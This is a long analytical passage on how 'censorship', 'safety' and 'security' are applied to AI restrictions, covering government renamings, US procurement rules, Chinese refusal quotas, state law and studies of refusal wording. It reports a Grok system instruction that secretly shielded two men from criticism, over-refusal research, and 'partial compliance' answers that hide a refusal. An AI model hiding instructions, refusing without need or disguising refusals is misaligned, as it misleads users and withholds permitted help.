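The military dispute is the hardest to reconcile with the prediction. The government gave distrust as its reason, and Fortune reports that Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" before Congress. Yet officials rarely used the word "censorship". It suggests that someone is preventing a weaker party from speaking or learning, which is a poor description of an army that wants fewer conditions on a weapon. "Veto" fits better because it implies that Anthropic had taken a power belonging to elected officials.

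xAI's ban on hate speech fails the test for a simpler reason. Musk's critics had wanted the posts stopped, and people rarely use a hostile word for something they asked for. So it matters whether critics object to the restriction itself, as well as to whoever imposes it. Gemini's soldiers add a further condition, since critics had nothing suppressed to point to.

Where the prediction is correct, other explanations often fit too. DeepSeek operates under Chinese law and a court ordered the Turkish block, so both cases count as censorship under even the narrowest definition, whether or not the speaker distrusts the state. Kendal and the users who found Grok's hidden instruction are better evidence, because no government had ordered either restriction. But the instruction protected two powerful men from criticism, so even someone who admired Musk might have objected to it.

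A cleaner comparison would keep the subject the same and vary only the company whose model refuses. Google came close to providing one in 2024, when it began making Gemini decline many questions about elections. Western commentators tended to call this caution, or excessive caution, while they called DeepSeek's political refusals censorship. But Google wanted to avoid errors about candidates of every party, while DeepSeek was protecting one party from discussion of its history. This difference in purpose might explain the difference in wording, even if trust played no part.

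People also use the word "censorship" about institutions they trust. Mark Zuckerberg, who complained of censorship at Meta, presumably did not distrust his own company. Distrust can also be the result, as von Csefalvay feared when he predicted that DeepSeek's refusals would make people suspicious of models in general. In these disputes, distrust seems to make a hostile word likely, but which word people choose depends more on who loses something and what they lose.

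### How fame distorts the sample

All of these restrictions became famous, some probably in part because people called them "censorship". This can make the word appear linked to distrust even where it is not.

Imagine 2,000 restrictions, half of them imposed by companies that the public distrusts. People call 10 per cent of each half censorship, so distrust doesn't affect whether they use the word. Newspapers then report 20 per cent of the cases in which people accuse a distrusted company of censorship, because these make the best stories, and 1 per cent of all the others. In the reported cases, people called 20 of the 29 restrictions by distrusted companies censorship (69 per cent), and one of the ten by trusted companies (10 per cent). A reader of the news would conclude that distrust makes people about seven times as likely to use the word.

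The real selection is probably less tidy, but the four disputes have other unusual features in common. Each involves a prominent company and a political quarrel already familiar to Americans, and most of the surviving quotations come from politicians, executives and professional commentators. Ordinary users who were refused an answer and didn't complain left no record. ChatGPT's 2024 instruction to refuse general questions about voting affected a very large audience but never caused as much controversy as Gemini's images of soldiers.

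A fairer sample would start with the restrictions rather than the words used for them. xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts, so a researcher could list every new limit that appears in them over a year and search for how people described each one. Most of the limits would probably have no public description.

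## How governments have named and renamed the subject

A government's choice of word can matter more than a company's, because official texts often come with staff, money or contract terms. In 2025 Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, less than four months apart. Comparing official texts from before and after the changes shows how much of the institutes' work changed with their names.

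### What Britain set up in 2023

The British institute has had four names. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with the same purpose, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, defined its task broadly, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

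*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic harms. "AI security" had the narrower meaning of protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them or steal information about them.

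The paper listed four areas for early evaluations: help for people who want to build weapons or commit cybercrime, effects on society, the strength of existing safeguards, and loss of human control. It placed biased output and systemic discrimination under effects on society. It did not mention freedom of speech.

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described its first experiments on bias. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as each teenager's friend, recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. For a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13 and 74 per cent.

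The researchers also tested image generators and found that the prompt "a poor white person" sometimes produced mostly non-white faces. Conservative critics of Google's Gemini made a similar complaint that same month, so research on bias could produce findings that either political side would want.

### "Security" replaces "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same document Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security".

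These statements are consistent only if bias had never been part of the work, and the founding paper and the experiment on career advice show that it had been. The exclusion of freedom of speech is odder, because the founding paper had never included it. Perhaps the government wanted to reassure people who thought "safety" meant policing opinions, though it did not give this reason.

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, sees the change as part of a British strategy of aligning itself with President Trump. Earlier that week Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, wrote instead that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

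The new name also changed the meaning of "security". Under the 2023 definitions, stopping someone from making a chemical weapon with a model's help was safety, and stopping someone from stealing the model was security. By 2025 "security" covered chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse, all of which involve a person who means harm. Bias, such as a model steering poorer teenagers away from diplomacy, can occur without anyone meaning harm, so the new word gives some reason to leave it out. But a model can also escape human control without anyone meaning harm, and Kyle's letter still included that risk, so the word alone did not decide what the institute would study.

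Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, warned that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might go unaddressed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also quotes Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, who called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". A defender of the move could answer that universities can study bias, whereas only governments have the secret information needed to test for some national security threats. The 2023 paper had also argued that only governments have this information, but it did not treat that as a reason to drop bias.

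Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are trustworthy) and a grant programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports that the programme paid out a little over £465,000 for four projects and ended in March 2025, weeks after Kyle's letter. In one project, researchers had language models rank nearly identical CVs under different names and found racial and gender bias that varied with the job. The programme cost less than half of one per cent of the £100 million the government first put into the taskforce.

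The 2023 paper also listed a government unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, among those whose work on societal harms the institute would build on. The unit was later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and its *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced in January that other teams would absorb its work. In October, a minister told Parliament that the unit's main areas were now embedded across the department (Murray, 2025). Some research on bias may well continue there, but without the unit that used to lead it.

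### What the institute did under its new name

The institute's later publications show more continuity than its critics expected. The table compares the 2023 plans and early experiments with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, and its more recent lists of research areas.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Among the first subjects for evaluation | Missing from the research areas |
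| Weapons and cyberattacks | A main subject | Still a main subject |
| Loss of control | A main subject | Still a main subject, with research on alignment |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of the work on society | A research area called "human influence" |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | A new team working with the Home Office |
| Society's growing dependence on AI | No separate programme | A new research area called "societal resilience" |

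Meyer overstated the change in writing that the institute was no longer watching risks to society and no longer seemed to focus on AI running out of control. By May 2025 the institute had built a set of 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, shows that its Societal Impacts team still existed and was studying crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering. Work on misinformation had therefore survived the renaming in some form, but the advertisement did not mention bias.

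The AI Security Institute also kept using the word "safety", announcing a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 "to strengthen frontier AI safety". But it changed how it described its past work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its evaluations since November 2023 as covering areas "critical to national security and public safety", a description that does not easily fit an experiment on careers advice.

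In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, and the AI minister spoke of "AI safety and security". The increase came 20 months after the renaming, under a different prime minister and after AI had become far more capable, so there is little reason to credit the new name. The name also did not give the institute power over companies. The institute was not a regulator in 2023 and relied on developers for access to their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, which still calls it the "AI Safety Institute", mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

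With the renaming, the government dropped one subject, added one team and continued most of the programme. The sentence excluding bias probably mattered more than the change from "safety" to "security", since the government could have written it under either name.

### Lutnick's charge of censorship

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly develops voluntary standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that for far too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of ..."

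Lutnick gave no example of this censorship. The institute tested models under voluntary agreements, so it could not order a company to remove or change anything. His wording echoes President Trump's January 2025 order on federal censorship, but that order concerned speech on identifiable platforms. Lutnick pairs "censorship" with "regulations", which encourages readers who dislike one to object to the other, although a requirement to test for bioweapons need not restrict anyone's opinions.

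Lutnick then promised that innovators would no longer be limited "by these standards", and that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". He thus describes national security as a pretext and, two sentences later, as a goal. On the most charitable reading, he was separating real threats from political aims that he believed officials had passed off as security. CAISI's list of tasks partly supports this reading, since it directs the centre to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

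Much of that work had begun under the old name. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, and both were still working with CAISI a year later. CAISI's newer tasks were to check foreign AI systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and to protect American companies from what the department called burdensome foreign regulation.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models that September and found that they repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models used for comparison. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, had used the word "censorship" against American officials a few months earlier.

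Some of the institute's priorities changed before its name did. Wired reported in March 2025, about three months before Lutnick announced the new name, that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. It no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and it asked the partners to work on reducing "ideological bias". The sequence suggests that the new priorities came from the new administration rather than from the new name.

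### "Woke AI" becomes a contract term

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on government purchases of AI. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a destructive ideology. It counts "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" as part of DEI, along with the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

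Its three examples are an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements, and a model that said people should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first altered what it was asked to show, the second refused a request and the third gave an opinion. The word "woke" covers all three, as it covered both of Gemini's faults in 2024.

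Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can therefore comply with the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If it breaks the contract and fails to correct the problem, it must pay to remove the model.

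The detailed instructions the order needed came on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money. His memo uses milder language than the order but sets more exact obligations. Its title drops "woke", and its restatement of the neutrality principle omits "such as DEI".

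Vought requires agencies to request at least four things from a company selling a language model:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or training data, including known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

An agency can ask for more information, especially if the public will use the model. It may ask which outputs the company restricts through "content moderation and safety filters", what the system prompt contains, and how the model performed in tests for political bias. It may also ask whether the company changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include California's and China's. Someone worried about hidden censorship could welcome these questions, although Vought describes the restrictions in the industry's own words.

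Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo is not binding for national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where feasible. It expires after two years unless his office decides otherwise.

### How the Department of Energy applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) applies the order through a clause for the department's contracting officers to insert in contracts. By default, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", correct what it finds at its own expense, and warn the department before making major changes to its safety policies or content moderation. If it does not fix a breach in time, the department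 may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

This clause is stricter than the order in one respect. Under the order, a developer can build in an ideological judgement if users can readily find out about it. The department repeats that exception in its definitions, but the clause itself makes an exception only when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A company that openly disclosed its model's political slant might therefore comply with the order and still break its contract.

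In other respects, the department kept ideas that the order's title seems to reject. Its guidance refers to the government's duty to "serve all citizens equitably" and requires officials to consider civil rights before they buy. The guidance does not yet cover the large contracts for companies and universities to run the national laboratories, because the department found the rules hard to apply to research.

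The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an official asks a chatbot to check 50 factual claims from each of two parties' leaflets, and ten of the first party's claims are false but only two of the second party's. An accurate, truth-seeking chatbot will contradict the first party five times as often, so a crude test that counted contradictions would find a systematic bias against that party. A test based on one essay in favour of each party would avoid this problem. So the meaning of "neutral" depends heavily on who writes the test, and the clause provides for tests that the government defines or approves.

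### A customer's choice or pressure on speech

Supporters of the order can argue that it ends an ideology that companies had imposed. Developers decide how a model should treat race, sex and politics, and a civil servant who uses it to draft a public notice has not agreed to those decisions. The government serves people of every party, so it has good reason to buy a tool that favours no party. The order also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, and nobody has to sell to the government.

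Opponents can reply that the order is itself an attempt to control speech. It names only one ideology, and it treats systemic racism, which many scholars study as a fact about society, as a distortion of facts. The order does not define "dogma", so a company that fears losing its contract will try to guess what officials dislike. *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this risk in the administration's wider policy, observing that platforms may limit political speech to avoid outputs the administration would consider too "woke".

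A lot depends on whether the condition affects only what the government buys. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American groups adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. The order affects only the government's purchase if a company gives agencies a separately configured version of its model, but the government's preferences also reach the public if the company retrains the model everybody uses. The order applies to how a model is "developed", which suggests training, but a company might satisfy a particular agency with a different system prompt.

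The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for political bias is some evidence that the order influenced companies beyond their government contracts, although they may have wanted such tests anyway. Comparing how the public and government versions of a model answer the same political questions would give better evidence, as would tracking which kinds of slant lead agencies to send notices of non-compliance. If agencies sent notices only for left-leaning answers, the claim to neutrality would be hard to defend.

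Of all the American changes, this one most clearly altered companies' duties. But those duties come from the contract terms, and Vought removed "woke" from his title without weakening them. The word may have helped win political support for the order, though.

### "Censorship" in the 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of proposals for AI legislation. One of its seven parts has the heading "Preventing Censorship and Protecting Free Speech". In that part, the White House asks Congress to stop the federal government from coercing technology companies to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also asks Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate what information the platform provides.

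Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers conclude that "censorship" in the framework mainly means government coercion. That is close to the narrow definition Moses defends, and narrower than the usage in the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry. The introductory sentence is about preventing "AI systems" from being used to censor lawful political expression. It is broader than the two requests, neither of which would restrict a company that chose to use AI this way.

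The redress proposal might apply to the administration's own purchasing rules. A contractor could argue that a clause on how a model must answer by default dictates the information the model provides. The government could reply that it is only describing what it wants to buy. The framework does not define "coercing" or "dictate", so Congress would have to settle the question.

The framework uses the word "censorship" for only some restrictions. It also recommends that Congress give parents control over the content their children see and require features that reduce the risk of self-harm. A chatbot would probably have to decline some requests to comply, but the framework puts these proposals under the heading of protecting children.

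ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) points out that the White House framework creates no legal obligations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News in *White House unveils its first federal AI framework* that he wanted Congress to act "this year". Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers called early adoption a remote prospect in an election year, and EDUCAUSE Review's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* predicted that child safety would move faster than the partisan parts. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposals as not enacted in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), based on a copy collected on 1 July, and the section on censorship had not changed any duties or budgets by then.

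### Political control as safety in China

China regulates chatbots under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article also forbids terrorist and obscene content and requires providers to take steps against discrimination.

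A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass an assessment of its *anquan*. The Chinese word means both safety and security, so Kyle's change of name would be hard to translate. In February 2024 a national standards committee explained how providers should carry out the assessment. It listed 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values and going on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of individual rights. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

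Under the 2024 document, a provider must keep at least 2,000 questions for testing the content of the model's answers, at least 500 more that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a 300-question sample from the list it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of the same size from the list it should not refuse.

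The 5 per cent limit is a rule against over-refusal, written by a state that also requires refusals. It has a political purpose, because the questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore cannot protect itself by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. A separate test checks whether at least 90 per cent of a sample of the chatbot's answers are acceptable. In Ball and Hackemann's terms, the refusals are censorship, while answers slanted by the rules would be manipulation.

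Both the Chinese rules and the American purchasing order let a government judge the political content of a model's answers, but the Chinese rules reach much further. They bind every public service and leave users with no lawful alternative, while the American order applies to what agencies buy and accepts disclosure as a way to comply. In China, "safety" also covers discrimination, which the British government had decided its institute would no longer study.

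### Counting deaths and dollars in state law

American state laws use "safety" in a much narrower sense. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form.

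The largest developers have to publish how they deal with these risks, and every developer of a frontier model has to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers in November 2026. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month that SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

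The table applies four official definitions to three possible outputs.

| Output | British "safety", 2023 | British "security", 2025 | Chinese *anquan* | California's "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with making a nerve agent | Included | Included | Included | Included, if the likely harm is large enough |
| Career advice that depends on the parents' jobs | Included | Excluded | Possibly included, as discrimination | Excluded |
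| An essay urging people to remove the ruling party | Not mentioned | Excluded, as a matter of free speech | Included | Excluded |

All four definitions include the nerve agent, so a reader who knew only that a government had acted for "safety" could not tell whether it also wanted the essay suppressed. California's SB 53 imposes duties but does not require a chatbot to refuse any political request. A company in California can still call such a refusal "safety", but it cannot cite SB 53 as the reason. The law's official title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not contain the word "safety".

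## Experiments and surveys on the effect of wording

Researchers can assign words at random in an experiment, which they can't do with the record of public debate. Survey researchers have tested questions about free speech this way since the 1940s.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In a 1941 study, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75 per cent of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54 per cent of the second group would forbid them. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the wording seems to have changed about a fifth of the answers. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report that a later project found the same effect in 36 samples from ten countries.

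One explanation is that agreeing to a ban feels more extreme than withholding permission, so people want stronger reasons for it. If so, critics benefit from saying that a company "bans" a subject, and the company benefits from saying that its chatbot "does not discuss" it. But Rugg's respondents were choosing a rule themselves, whereas someone who reads about a refusal is judging a rule a company has already made.

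The harsher word may also change how people weigh arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three Polish experiments, with 655 people in total, that presented arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. People considering whether to forbid something judged the two sides more evenly than people considering whether to allow it, and moved further from their original opinion. The researchers suspect that "forbid" puts people on their guard, while "allow" suggests nothing needs reconsidering. By analogy, the word "censorship" might lead some readers to examine a refusal more closely instead of simply turning them against it, but these experiments did not test that word.

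### "Freedom" in eleven countries

Silber and colleagues studied a smaller change of wording. In 1974 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had asked Americans whether an opponent of religion who wanted to make a speech in their community should be "allowed to speak". Other respondents read "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised support for the speech from 65.8 to 71.7 per cent. They add no information about the speaker or the speech, so the result is close to a pure framing effect.

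Between 2013 and 2015, Silber and colleagues put both versions to 23,370 people in eleven countries.

| Country | Change in support when the question mentioned freedom (percentage points) | "Free" or "freedom" in the national anthem |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (two samples) | +4.3 and +8.0 | Yes |
| Taiwan | +5.8 | Yes |
| Netherlands | +4.1 | Yes |
| Canada | +3.5 | Yes |
| United States | +2.8 | Yes |
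| Norway | +1.9 | No |
| Sweden | +1.2 | Yes |
| Denmark | +0.5 | No |
| Iceland | −0.1 | No |
| United Kingdom | −0.2 | No |
| France | −0.9 | No |

The effect was statistically significant only in the first five countries. Silber and colleagues argue that mentioning freedom works where people particularly value it. In the eight countries for which they had survey data on how far people identified with someone who "likes to be free", the effect was larger where more people did. To include all eleven countries, they checked whether each country's national anthem mentions freedom. The average effect was 3.8 points in countries whose anthem does and 0.2 points in the others.

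The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The first analysis uses three variables to explain differences among only eight countries. The anthem is a crude measure, since using it puts Sweden among the countries that prize freedom but leaves out France, whose national motto begins with liberty. In every country, between 79 and 94 per cent of people would have allowed the speech anyway, which also left little room for opinion to change.

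Silber and colleagues also found that, in the countries where the word had an effect, the effect was weaker among highly educated people. They think these people had already recognised that the question was about freedom and did not need the word to remind them. "Censorship" may work in a similar way. It could remind readers that a refusal raises a question of free expression, with little effect on those who had already thought of that. It might also have more effect in Germany than in Britain. However, "censorship" is also an accusation, and it could offend people who care little about freedom in general.

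### Who calls a removal censorship

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, gave everyone the same wording and studied who would choose the word "censorship" themselves. In summer 2021 they showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each from a bank of 18, one that suited the respondent's own party and one that suited the opposing party. For example, a headline that suited Republicans was that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Respondents also read that independent fact-checkers had established that both headlines were false.

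Appel and colleagues asked people whether a social media company should remove a headline. They then told people to imagine that the company had removed it and asked, "Would you use the word 'censorship' to describe this action?"

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
| I would report the headline as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| I would call its removal censorship | 29% | 65% |

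Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want a false headline removed and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship. Disagreement about the facts explains little of this gap. Respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the notice, but the gap was about as large among those who agreed that a headline was false.

In each party, the share who wanted removal and the share who would call it censorship add up to almost 100 per cent. This would happen if people used "censorship" to mean any removal they opposed. The totals cannot prove this, because they do not show whether the people who opposed removal were the same people who would call it censorship, and the censorship figures exclude those who answered "don't know".

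These results support the rival view to the claims about framing, that people pick words to fit opinions they already have. Everyone read the same question about the same kind of removal, so the parties' different answers must come not from the wording but from differences between the respondents themselves, such as their values or their trust in the companies.

The results also contradict part of the rival claim, that people use "censorship" tactically. Neither Republicans nor Democrats applied the word more readily when the removed headline helped their own side. Democrats were somewhat tactical about removal itself, since 75 per cent wanted to remove a headline that suited Republicans and 64 per cent one that suited Democrats. In this experiment, people seem to have used the word to express a general attitude to removing content rather than loyalty to whoever benefits.

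In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide hypothetical cases. Most respondents preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech, and they were more willing to act if the consequences were severe or the account's owner had posted misinformation before. The owner's partisanship made little or no difference, but Republican respondents were consistently less willing than Democrats to delete posts or penalise accounts.

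Over a longer period, it is less clear that values come before labels. Appel and colleagues note that Republican leaders had spent years describing the removal of online content as censorship, and that their voters may have adopted this view. They also cite 2009 research that found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans. Deeply held moral values would not normally move between parties so quickly. If voters learned their attitudes from their leaders' vocabulary, the label shaped the values that now determine who uses it. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish this from Republican leaders following their voters.

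### Opinion about moderation in general

In most places, most people support moderation of harmful posts when it is not called censorship. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people in a ten-country survey, run with the Technical University of Munich, wanted platforms to restrict harmful content such as physical threats and defamation. This was true even in the United States. Tech Policy Press's *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, an article on the results, adds that 63 per cent of Americans leaned against free speech where it might lead to violence.

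The researchers also asked people to place themselves on an eleven-point scale between platforms with no content moderation and platforms with no misinformation. Most people leaned towards the second, though Americans less than others. The two ends are not quite opposites, because the first is a practice that a company can stop and the second is a result that no company can guarantee. The second description also leaves out the lawful posts that a company would remove by mistake while trying. The researchers might well have found less support if they had described that end as "platforms that censor all misinformation".

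Writers can also label survey answers after people have given them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 Americans in early 2025, and Calvert reports slightly more support than before for leaving false information alone. His headline calls this "growing skepticism toward federal censorship". But he says the answers concerned technology companies as well as the government, and people may oppose government action against false information for practical reasons, without thinking of it as censorship. The headline is a fair reading if one already shares Calvert's view that such action is censorship.

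### What people want from AI services

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked similar questions about AI. In March 2024 they asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany to rate the importance of four criteria for choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Criterion | United States | Germany |
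|---|---|---|
| The service is accurate and reliable | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures prevent illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| The AI encourages positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans put accuracy first, while Germans put safety slightly ahead of it. Both cared least about an AI that promotes a better society, which is roughly what critics accused Google of attempting with Gemini's pictures. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that adjusting a model's answers gets less support when it serves contested values than when it addresses widely shared concerns.

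This does not show that the word "safety" makes a restriction popular, because the four criteria differ in meaning as well as wording. The safety criterion also combines illegal, dangerous and harmful content, so someone thinking of bombs and someone thinking of insults could both have answered 6. Respondents did not have to give up anything for safety, such as answers to lawful questions.

The most surprising result is that people who strongly supported free speech considered safety measures slightly more important than other people did. In earlier research on social media, such people tended to resist moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a model's output as equivalent to human speech. Another possible explanation is that some of these supporters tend to give high ratings in general, since they also rated accuracy and reducing bias higher. They may also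 want a safe product for themselves while thinking that a company has no right to decide what others may read.

If Jungherr and Rauchfleisch are right, "censorship" could be a weaker accusation against a chatbot than against a social media platform, because many people would not think anyone's speech was at stake. The word could also persuade them that it is. The survey does not show which effect the word has, because no respondent read it.

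### How a model words its refusal

Several experiments have varied what a chatbot writes when it refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 Americans, each of whom judged eight answers. Before each one, participants read a reason for asking. For example, someone requesting classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. The answer then took one of five forms:

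- a bare refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that suggests a related, safer subject
- partial compliance, a vague and general answer that never mentions refusing
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came second, and it reduced ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. The assigned reason for asking made little difference overall. However, participants were playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously they took it.

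Partial compliance succeeds partly because it does not look like a restriction. Zheng and colleagues say it creates an "illusion of compliance". A developer that followed these ratings closely could therefore reduce complaints while making its restrictions harder to contest, the combination that worries Ball and Hackemann. People who rated such an answer highly were content with it, but they may not have accepted the company's right to withhold the rest.

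Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how much an explanation helps when refusals recur. They gave 599 people 18 factual questions with answers prepared in advance. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusal was either a bare statement that the AI was unable to answer or the same statement with a short reason, such as that it "couldn't find sufficient relevant information".

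When the system refused twice, the added reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate than true ones. They rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered, so refusing did not make it seem more careful.

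A few words can thus make a refusal more acceptable, at least while refusals are rare. But those words gave people a reason for the refusal, not a new name for it. The reason was a lack of knowledge, so a company that withholds an answer its model could easily give needs a different defence. People seem to judge refusals on moral grounds more harshly. *RAW*, a paper by Kireyev (2026) on how users react to refusals, cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's share of wins from 36 to 8 per cent.

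Kireyev used existing chat logs to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and grant a nearly identical request from another. He compared such conversations and obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates for different models and groups of users. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

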